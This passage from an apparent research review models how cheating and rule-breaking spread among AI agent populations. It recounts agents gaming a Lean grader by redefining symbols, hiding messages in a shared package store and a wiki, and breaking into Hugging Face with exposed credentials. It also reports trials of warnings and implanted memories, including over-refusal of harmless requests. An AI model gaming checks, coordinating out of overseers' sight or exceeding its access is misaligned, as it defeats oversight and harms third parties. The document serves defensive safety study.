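The equation also describes the average population, which can mislead when all the agents share one attempt. Suppose κ = 1 and μ = 0.2, so a success increases the population by 80% and a failure shrinks it by 20%. At a success rate of 25%, the average population grows by 5% per attempt, but a typical one shrinks by about 2%, because a few lucky runs pull up the average. For typical runs to grow, the success rate must exceed 27.5%, which in this example requires about 7,800 agents instead of 463.

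In the model, the population can grow without limit mainly because Crawley and Tanaka assume that each success adds agents in proportion to N. If each success opened up a fixed amount of computing power instead, additions would level off while losses kept rising with N, and the population would settle at some finite size. They also assume that larger populations are no easier to detect and that pooling work never becomes a bottleneck. They present the model as a toy and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold.

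They advise increasing the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measuring how success rates change with that number, and repeating this for every new model. Very little data exists for such an estimate. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks only cover groups of up to 16.

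## Observations of running agent populations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted the first case, so they knew where each outbreak began. In 2026, large groups of agents began to cheat or break rules together although nobody had planted the behaviour. An agent in such a group may have picked up the behaviour from another agent, or it may have arrived at it separately because it runs on the same model as the others and faces the same problem. Doctors face a similar question when many guests at a wedding fall ill, since the guests may have infected one another or eaten the same contaminated food.

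### Telling contagion from a shared cause

Homophily is an even bigger problem among agents that run on one model than among people, but operators' records can help.

An exposure log records what each agent read and when. If an agent adopted a behaviour before seeing any sign of it, the log rules out contagion. If the agent saw the behaviour first, contagion is possible but not certain, because the agent might have developed it anyway.

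Timing helps show that a behaviour spread between agents when adoptions closely follow exposures. It can mislead when agents start similar tasks together, because they tend to run out of honest options at about the same time and may then adopt the same behaviour independently.

A comparison group is more informative. Suppose a share p₁ of the agents that saw a behaviour adopted it, along with a share p₀ of matched agents that had the same model, instructions and task but never saw it. Contact then accounts for this fraction of the adoptions among exposed agents:

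(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If 90% of exposed agents adopt a behaviour (p₁), contact accounts for two thirds of those adoptions when the rate among unexposed agents (p₀) is 30%, but one ninth when p₀ is 80%. A high adoption rate among exposed agents is therefore weak evidence that contact spreads the behaviour unless p₀ is also known.

Operators can also restart the agents with the channel between them removed. If the behaviour returns at the same rate, contact wasn't necessary.

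Arbitrary details also help distinguish copying from independent invention. Two agents might separately decide to leave notes for others, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd file name.

### Google DeepMind's research swarm

Google DeepMind asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, some of them unsolved. The researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate, but wrote their paper about cheating instead. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describe the cheating in detail.

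The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the software added it to a shared library and closed that problem to everyone else. Agents could also post on a bulletin board and message one another. Their instructions forbade cheating, on penalty of rejection with zero credit.

In the first 57 minutes the agents solved 37 problems properly. An agent called prover-theta then found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which left the wording intact but made the statement trivially true. The grader accepted the result and the library published it. Agents browsing the library for useful techniques found the false proofs, worked out the trick and saved it in their reference files. Within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems this way.

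Nine agents exploited the flaw outright, and five more did so after first refusing. Another 24 refused and objected, and 62 never noticed the flaw. The overall figure of 14% is a poor measure of how contagious the exploit was, because the outbreak ended when the problems ran out. Apart from prover-theta, 37 agents evidently knew about the exploit, and 13 of them (35%) used it. That rate is also rough, because an agent that saw a false proof and ignored it may have been counted as "unaware", and some objectors might have used the exploit if the run had lasted longer.

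The trail through the library is better evidence of contagion than the timing, because it shows agents taking the method from files that others had submitted. The timing also looks like contagion. If agents had been discovering the flaw separately at a steady rate, the chance that all 13 later cheats would fall in the last 27 of the 84 minutes would have been less than one in a million. But the rate probably wasn't steady. Agents presumably solved the easier problems first, so by the time prover-theta found the flaw, most were stuck on hard ones and had more reason to look for a way round the grader.

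The 62 unaware agents can't serve as an unexposed comparison group, because any agent that discovered the flaw by itself would have counted as an exploiter. The Next Web reports that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, so the first discovery was not a fluke. Repeating the run without the library would show how many agents find the flaw with no example to copy.

The agents that changed their minds gave reasons that fit the "permission" explanation of Vaid's results. After seeing other agents cheat without consequence, one wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others gave up on honest work because cheating agents kept closing problems they were still trying to solve. An agent could feel this pressure without reading a false proof. The basic epidemic models have no term for it, because their infected members affect others only by infecting them.

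Objections also arose without being planted, and they moved through the same channels as the cheat. An agent called prover-beta alerted three others privately. Another, prover-rho, announced on the public board that all the problems had been solved with "local notation hacks". That post came too late to do harm, but a warning that names the method could teach it to agents that hadn't noticed it. Clark notes that prover-zeta and prover-iota both cheated but also reported the flaw and proposed fixes. The reports had no effect because nobody was reading them during the run, and agents had no way to remove a false proof from the library.

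### The agents behind the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts.

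The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents shared a store of software packages and found ways to leave messages in it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
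|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training leave notes for one another in the package store |
| 6 July | After an outage, OpenAI replaces the store, which erases the messages |
| 7 July | Testing resumes, with tens of thousands of agents |
| 8 July | Agents set up two new message boards about five hours apart |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posts them |
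| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others join in |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at about 01:30 UTC |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

About 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, which reached private data and source code. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

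METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents because most of the transcripts were extremely long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and made errors that took the investigators some time to catch. Most of the reported times are also reconstructions. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classifications of motive.

### How agents came to the same channel

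The agent that started the main board on 8 July didn't know that other agents had started a board five hours earlier by a different method. It had noticed that it could create folders in the store, and hours later, after deciding that its task was impossible, it used a folder name to ask for help. At least two agents therefore had the same idea independently.

OpenAI's replacement of the store on 6 July also unintentionally tested whether agents would start exchanging messages again. It erased everything that agents had written since May, and OpenAI had blocked some of the routes they had used. The first transcripts after testing resumed begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by 17:00 the next day, so they did not need to read the old messages to restart.

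However, the restart did not change the model's weights. OpenAI found that during training, agents had sometimes written notes into shared systems as a memory aid or a test. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began to collaborate, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The research model was in training while the first message board was active. Behaviour that spread by contagion in May could therefore have become a tendency in the weights by July, and so a shared cause of behaviour in every agent on that model.

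The tasks were another shared cause. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. They had more time both to run out of honest options and to come across the messages, so this pattern fits either explanation.

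The board's growth is similarly ambiguous. Fifty-three agents posted in the first three hours, and another 23 joined in the next three. Growth would slow like this if an outbreak were running out of susceptible agents, or if a fixed group of agents were searching the same store and finding the board one after another. Numbers rose again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, so an SI curve fitted to the number of agents on the board would partly measure OpenAI's launch schedule.

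METR traced a smaller invention, the personal mailbox, in more detail. The practice started separately at least twice and then spread by copying. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder to serve as its mailbox, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main board was cluttered, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Other agents adopted this second agent's convention. One of them looked inside an existing mailbox, noted that the convention was new, and made its own mailbox with the same style of name.

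The agents' own explanations can't establish whether a behaviour spread between them or arose independently. The agent that founded the main board concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but its own messages had apparently inspired them.

### What spread on the board

The evidence for contact is much stronger for what agents did once they were on the board. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another reproduced the method and posted it. By then, about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part in the attack. The share soon passed 90% among the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have turned to one company's servers within hours of each other without having read about it.

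But this 90% is p₁. The data cover only agents that used the board, so there is no p₀ from similar agents that never found it. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably wouldn't have discovered the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them more susceptible. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, just 6% of them were on the board. An epidemic model that gave the whole population a 90% chance of infection on exposure would probably overstate the danger.

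Two earlier incidents also suggest that p₀ was above zero. In May, an agent in a training run used a publicly exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file. Later that month, agents in an unrelated run used six such credentials to set up a relay there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the later activity to the July breach. Agents could evidently think of misusing Hugging Face accounts without the July board, although these incidents were far smaller than the attack.

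One agent's reasoning cited both the impossible task and its peers' behaviour: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's AI analysts looked for motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer (the program that marks the test) in 97, a direct assignment from another agent in 25 and a wish to help other agents in 21. The impossible tasks seem to have given the agents most of their motive, while the board gave them the target and the method.

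Agents were interested in the scorer because of a mistaken belief. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit it because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed at once. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to fool the supposed check.

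This belief had several sources. The task instructions warned that other approaches would fail, and agents had read a paper describing the test. Some also learned it from the board. When a new agent arrived with the founder's task, the founder passed on its notes and described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would check how an agent had got the flag. To find out how much the board contributed, one could search the transcripts for agents that held the belief before they read any messages.

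Agents had no easy way to correct the mistake because submitting an answer ended the run, so an agent that submitted the calculated flag and passed couldn't come back to tell the others. Some agents left scripts behind to report what happened after they submitted, but the successful ones revealed little more than that some program had read the flag. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag, for fear that seeing it would disqualify them, and these warnings discouraged the one test that could have disproved the belief. In an epidemic model, the belief's recovery rate would be close to zero, although a single observed success might have corrected most of the population.

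Very few agents resisted. METR describes one that recognized the attack as malicious and didn't take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans, but none of them did. In DeepMind's swarm, almost a quarter of the agents objected. More of them may have objected because the swarm ran on a different model, because it had an official channel for complaints, or because its agents hadn't had to go looking for where the cheating happened.

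Contact between agents sometimes restrained them. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

The messages also outlasted many of the agents that wrote them. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method of signing messages that the first group had developed. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. These agents may never have run at the same time as the earlier ones.

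### A German wiki and Moltbook

OpenAI's agents had already built another channel in mid-June. Clark reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task was to look things up on the web, and they were supposed to have read-only access. They found a way to post anyway and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

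An agent that takes an answer from a wiki gets it by contact. Agents may still have come up with the idea of using a wiki this way independently, as they did with the message boards in July. Activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company stepped in. It isn't clear whether OpenAI closed the channel or stopped the agents, so the drop doesn't show whether the agents would have kept cheating without the channel.

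Models from more than one developer have used unplanned channels to communicate. Anderson cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. He suggests that the way developers train agents to work under a coordinating agent may contribute to this behaviour. If several companies use similar training, their models could share the tendency even if their agents never interact.

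Moltbook is a social network designed for AI agents to interact with each other, and it had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched real activity on the site for self-spreading ideas. They found several attempts but no evidence of very successful spread. Similarly, they failed to get an idea past its first reader on a local copy of the site. But such a search could miss an idea whose wording changed at every step, as happened with some ideas in the chain experiments.

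It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and infer transmission where there was none. The texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved kept drifting towards the same vocabulary of resonance, mirrors, echoes and frequencies, largely regardless of the ideology they expressed. This is partly because a language model wrote the variations, but it suggests that models associate these words with spreading ideas. Two Moltbook agents that both write about "resonance" may therefore never have read each other's posts. The slogan for an invented cryptocurrency, one of the test ideas, would be a much better tracer, since two agents are unlikely to come up with "$67coin" independently. The same caution applies to the Moltbook study of phrases and memes described earlier.

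### Which data each case has

| Case | Record of exposure | Timing | Unexposed comparison | Restart without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind swarm | Library files and messages | To the minute | None that is usable | Repeat runs, but none reported without the library |
| Hugging Face breach | Messages and transcripts | Approximate | None | Messages erased, but a new store provided |
| German wiki | Posts | Approximate | None reported | Sharp drop after OpenAI found out, cause unclear |
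| Moltbook | Posts, but not who read them | Times of posts | None reported | None reported |

None of these observations has a comparison group, but OpenAI could create one for the Hugging Face case. It could give the impossible tasks to agents in a sealed copy of the internet, each with its own package store, and count how many try to break into outside systems. A second group would get the same tasks along with messages from the July board.

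OpenAI has already built part of this, a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary runs, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products. The rate of spontaneous starts therefore depends heavily on the set-up, so both groups would need the same set-up as the agents in July. Ideally they would also run on the same model, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but only about one in twenty of the agents involved ran on it.

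## Trials of immunization, warnings and cures

Hundreds of agents had taken part in the July breach before Hugging Face shut out the last of them. According to epidemic theory, it is better to immunize agents before an outbreak. Trials on agents have mostly measured how well immunization works, though some have also examined its drawbacks.

### A warning in the system prompt

In the *Mind Viruses* chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues made agents almost immune by adding a one-paragraph warning to the end of SOUL.md. They told each agent that some others carry "patterns of thought or goals that attempt to spread themselves", and that it should recognize these and help to stop them. They also told it that a request to do something and pass it on to the next agent is a mind virus, and that it should refuse.

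None of the four action texts spread among agents with this paragraph. The researchers then evolved new texts against it, using only Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. The model that wrote the new versions had access to the failed conversations, which showed what the texts had to get round. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond the first hop. One version of the cryptocurrency advertisement infected its first contact about 5% of the time, by presenting the instruction to spread as a useful tip between colleagues. In a few cases an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the text on, which could still harm the agent's user but does not add to R0.

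The warning works by pointing to the explicit instruction to spread that these texts depend on. It may not stop behaviours that spread without one. Vaid's agents, for example, copied cheats from a record in which nobody had asked them to pass anything on.

Because SOUL.md loads in every session, the protection should last until someone edits the file. But agents can edit it themselves, and many of the evolved texts included requests to do so. An operator would therefore do better to put the warning in a part of the system prompt that agents can't change. Each agent had only ten turns per meeting, so the trials don't show whether the warning still works late in a session that runs for days.

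In many meetings, the warned agent also cured its infected partner by persuading it to rewrite its SOUL.md file. One cured agent wrote in the file that it should consult others about doubtful instructions and assume its own files could be compromised. These additions may have given it some immunity too.

Cures of this kind add recovery through contact to the SIS model. Let *p* be the share of agents that are permanently immune, and κ the rate at which an infected agent would be cured if everyone it met were immune. Then

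di/dt = βi(1 − p − i) − κpi − γi

While *i* is small, infections decline if

p > (β − γ) / (β + κ)

With β = 0.75 and γ = 0.25, R0 is 3. If immune agents never cure anyone, two thirds of the population must be immune. If they cure infected agents as fast as infected agents infect susceptible ones (κ = β), one third is enough. "Many" meetings is too vague to give an estimate of κ, but even a modest cure rate would reduce the share that must be immune.

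### Warnings from teammates

Vaid tested warnings that arrive during the work. An honest agent posted in the team chat, naming the faulty test and the rule against cheating. When the record showed an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated without a warning and 18 of 84 did with one.

Another experiment varied the number of warnings. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. The first warning therefore prevented about 80% of the cheating. If the second had independently prevented 80% of the rest, between two and three agents would still have cheated, close to the two observed. Warnings seem to act independently of one another, as exposures to infection do in simple contagion, although two cases of cheating after two warnings are too few to be sure.

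In the networks of 256 agents, the 64 planted honest agents either stayed silent or posted warnings. After three rounds, 30% of agents cheated in the silent networks and 12% in the warned ones. Vaid didn't choose well-connected agents to give the warnings, and every agent had only six neighbours. If agents saw only their neighbours' warnings, about 17% of them would have seen none. Cheating in the silent networks started at 11%, so the warnings may have stopped it from spreading without doing much to prevent agents from starting to cheat on their own.

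Warnings were much less effective once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted. With that label, 82% of warned agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

Part of the gap between accepted and unlabelled cheats comes from the starting point, since nearly every agent copies an accepted cheat. Vaid's estimates imply that a warning divided the odds of cheating by about 25 when the cheat was unlabelled and by about 7 when it was accepted. Without a warning, the odds for accepted cheats were roughly 32 to 1, so even dividing them by 25 would have left more than half of the agents cheating. The rest of the gap comes from the warning's weaker effect on accepted cheats, which fits the idea that agents treat acceptance as permission that a teammate has no power to withdraw.

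An honest agent's note in the shared record had almost no effect on cheating. With the note, 78 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 81 of 84 without it. The record also labelled the cheat as accepted, so the note may have failed for the same reason as the chat warnings, rather than because agents ignore notes in records.

This kind of protection therefore depends on timing. In DeepMind's swarm, the grader accepted each false proof immediately, so most objections came when they were least likely to work. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which would give warnings time to arrive. A chat warning protects an agent only while the warning remains in its context, so each new session needs the warning again.

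### Implanted memories

Telling agents to be careful can make them refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had started a research task, one of them received a message designed to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. The researchers never sent this message directly to the agent in charge of the robot, which would probably have obeyed without spreading it.

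They compared two defences, a general safety instruction in the system prompt and what they call a vaccine, a false memory of having safely handled a different malicious request. Each had a passive version, which was about refusing, and an active version, in which the agent also tried to stop the spread. In a separate test, agents received unusual but harmless requests.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
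|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 87% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 88% | 61% |
| Passive memory | 83% | 88% |
| Active memory | 90% | 88% |

These are averages over five OpenAI models from 2024. The differences in safety between the active memory and the two instructions are within the margin of error, but the differences in cooperation are large, and only the instructions made agents less cooperative. This is plausibly because a memory gives the agent one clear example, while an instruction to beware of suspicious messages leaves it to decide what is suspicious, and it can easily mistake an unusual request for a suspicious one.

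The effects varied widely between models. With either instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o never caused an explosion, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with one instruction and 17% with the other. GPT-3.5 caused explosions more often with the instructions than without them. For GPT-4o-mini, the passive memory made no difference, but the active memory raised the share of safe runs from 50% to 86%.

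Even the active memory prevented only 57% of explosions on average, cutting them from 23% of runs to 10%. The effect on each transmission was probably smaller, because the message often had to pass through several agents and a failure at any step could stop it.

How long an implanted memory lasts depends on the software. Peigné and colleagues made it the agent's first memory, so a program that discards the oldest entries would delete it first. Newer models may also recognize that the memory isn't theirs, as Claude Opus 4.5 often seemed to do with planted histories of misconduct. A memory recognized as planted might still work as an example, but that would need testing.

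### Labels and reminders

A simpler measure is to tell agents where each message comes from. Lee and Tiwari put the sender's name in front of every message from another agent, so that the recipient wouldn't mistake it for an instruction from the user. This alone reduced the success of their attacks by only 5%, but combined with an instruction never to modify the user's instructions, it cut the success rate to 3%. The instruction also did little alone, probably because agents need both the names to identify the user's instructions and a rule for how to treat them.

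Marking inserts a special symbol to separate users' text from agents' text. It stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after Lee and Tiwari adapted their prompt. Marking and name tags together stopped all attacks, though Lee and Tiwari expect that prompts generated by an algorithm could get past the tags. The software adds the tag to every message, so this protection doesn't wear off as a conversation grows.

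Reminding an agent of its instructions can backfire. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, had three agents play games in which they talked and then chose whether to cooperate or exploit one another. Before and after each game, an agent with a neutral prompt answered yes-or-no questions about its character. When all three players had that prompt, the Machiavellianism score of Llama-3.3-70B rose by 6 points out of 100. When another player was prompted to win by any means, the score rose by 36 points, so most of that increase seems to have come from the other player's influence.

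Repeating the system prompt at every turn increased the rise to 45 points. Adding statements that the agent had agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people kindly, reduced it to 4 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same pattern, while gpt-oss-120b hardly changed under any condition.

Chang and colleagues argue that the system prompt leaves out traits such as agreeableness, so repeating it doesn't reinforce them. But the prompt began by calling the agent a competitive game player, so a simpler possibility is that repeating it reminded the agent to compete. The success of the added statements is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they came from the same set of questions as the test, and an agent that has just read that it values kindness will probably say so when asked.

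The study also cites evidence that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation gets longer. If so, a warning there could become less effective within a session even if nobody deletes it.

### A cure that spreads

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a cure that spreads the same way as the infection. The infection is the attack from *Agent Smith*, in which agents pass around an altered image that makes them produce a harmful sentence. A few curing agents check their own answers for harmful content. When one finds some, it makes a harmless image that the agents' search software ranks above the infected one. Other agents then select the harmless image and pass it on.

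Let *i* be the share of infected agents and *c* the share that carry the cure. As in *Agent Smith*, only the agent that asks the question can pass on an image. It infects a susceptible partner with probability β, or protects one with probability δ. A cured agent cures an infected partner with probability ε, and an infected agent reinfects a cured partner with probability η. The changes per round are

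Δi = ½[βi(1 − i − c) − (ε − η)ic]
Δc = ½[δc(1 − i − c) + (ε − η)ic]

If agents never lose an image and the cure passes equally well to susceptible and infected partners, then δ = ε and the second equation becomes

Δc = ½c[ε(1 − c) − ηi]

Since *i* can't be larger than 1 − c, the bracket is at least (ε − η)(1 − c). So if ε is larger than η, the cure keeps spreading until every agent has it. The infection rate β doesn't appear in this condition, so a high β means that more agents catch the infection first, but it doesn't stop the cure from eventually reaching all of them.

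A cure that wins can still spread slowly. Once every agent carries one image or the other, the cure's share follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of (ε − η)/2. With ε = 0.8 and η = 0.2, the share takes about 23 rounds to rise from 3% to 97%.

In the main trials, 4 of 128 agents were curing agents. They lowered the peak share of agents producing the harmful output from nearly all to 55–78%, and by round 50 that share was no more than about 3%. But 84–92% of agents had been infected at some point by round 32. With so few curing agents, the cure mostly treated infections rather than preventing them, because no cure exists until the infection reaches a curing agent and that agent recognizes it. Using 16 curing agents lowered the peak to about 40%.

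Protection lasts only as long as the cure stays in an agent's album. Agents with small albums soon lost the cure and became susceptible again, so more of them were infected over the whole run. The proof excludes this case by assuming that agents never lose an image.

An attacker can also copy the cure and alter it until it outranks the original. When the researchers tried this, it caused a second, smaller outbreak. Wu and colleagues argue that defenders always have the easier task, because a cure only has to rank highly while an infected image must also cause harm. That seems plausible, but defenders still have to wait for each new version to reach a curing agent.

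The cure also depends on software that picks images by a score that the defender can raise. Persuading an agent to drop an idea is a different problem, for which the cures in *Mind Viruses* are better evidence. Another drawback of a self-spreading cure is that it needs the same open channel as the infection. An operator could close the channel and need no cure, but keeping it open for cures also leaves it open to the next attack.

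### Cutting links and protecting hubs

*G-Safeguard* (2025) describes a form of quarantine. A trained detector uses the network of messages to identify agents that an attacker has compromised, and the software removes their outgoing links before the next round. If R0 = 3, quarantine has to isolate more than two thirds of infected agents before they infect others in order to stop the spread.

When infection is rare, false alarms can silence more healthy agents than infected ones. If one agent in 100 is infected and the detector wrongly flags 5% of healthy agents, it silences about five healthy agents for each infected one. Quarantine also works only on links the operator knows about. OpenAI's agents sent messages through a store of software packages, which wouldn't have appeared on a map of their official channels.

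*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) instead protects stored memories, with checks when an agent saves a memory, retrieves one or reads another agent's. It gives each memory a trust score, which in one set-up starts at 0.78 if the task succeeded and 0.42 if it failed. If a flawed test records a cheat as a success, the memory of that cheat could therefore get the higher score, although the system also scores memories for risk.

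Some evidence suggests that hubs are important for spread among agents. *VirusCascade* (2026) planted a claim through one user in a recommendation system whose agents keep memories about users and items. The claim reached 34% of users who shared an item with the first user, 26% of those one step further away and 7% of the rest. Among the closest users, those connected through very popular items accounted for a disproportionate share of adoptions. This suggests checking the records of popular items first, but it doesn't show how much that would help.

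A direct test would give the same number of warnings to the best-connected agents in some runs and to random agents in others. Theory predicts a large difference only if the warning nearly always works and connections are very uneven, as in the earlier hub network.

### How many agents to protect

Suppose R0 is 3 and a warning has an efficacy of 0.9. The herd immunity formula gives a required coverage of

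f = (1 − 1/3) / 0.9 ≈ 74%

An operator who controls every agent's prompt has no obvious reason to stop at 74% coverage, because a prompt is easy to copy and every agent can have it at its next session. With full coverage, R0 falls to 0.3, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1.4 agents on average.

For a single operator, efficacy matters more than coverage. Full coverage stops outbreaks if efficacy is above 1 − 1/R0, which is 67% when R0 is 3. *AgentWorm*'s baseline assumptions imply an R0 of about 40 even for the most resistant model, because infections last 20 cycles, so efficacy would have to exceed 97.5%. If implanted memories blocked 57% of transmissions, they wouldn't be enough in either case.

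Partial coverage is still a problem when agents belong to many operators. If 60% of agents in an open network had the warning, R0 would be 3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 1.38, and outbreaks could still grow. Agents can also launch sub-agents whose prompts lack the warning, so an operator may have less than full coverage without knowing it.

A warning with an average efficacy of 90% may not stop a particular text at all. Copies of one model tend to fail together, so that text could still have an R0 of 3 with every agent warned. Researchers should therefore report efficacy for each text as well as the average.

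### When protection blocks useful ideas

Agents in a team are supposed to pick up one another's methods and corrections. A measure that makes them less receptive to everything can stop these from spreading along with harmful behaviours, whereas people lose nothing useful by becoming immune to measles.

Peigné and colleagues' passive instruction cut acceptance of harmless requests from 87% to 52%, about 0.6 times its previous level. If a useful practice spread through such requests with an R0 of 1.5, the instruction would lower R0 to 0.9 and the practice would die out. With the implanted memories instead, the practice would spread as before.

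The *Mind Viruses* warning could have a similar drawback, because its test is whether a message includes a request to pass it on, regardless of whether the message is harmful. An agent that took the test literally would refuse a security fix that came with a request to tell its teammates. It would also refuse the warning itself if another agent asked it to adopt the text and pass it on. One protected agent acknowledged that a message it had rejected might have been a genuine system test. Researchers could measure this drawback by sending warned agents a mix of useful and harmful messages, all with requests to pass them on, and counting how many of each they accept.

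Distrust can also make other protections less effective. Vaid's warnings worked because agents listened to their teammates, so agents trained to ignore advice from peers might ignore those warnings too.

These drawbacks are a better reason to immunize only some agents than any difficulty in reaching them all. An operator could give strict instructions only to agents that read messages from outside, and let the others cooperate freely. That would help against worms and planted ideas but not against behaviours that start inside the team, as most of the early cheating in Vaid's networks did.
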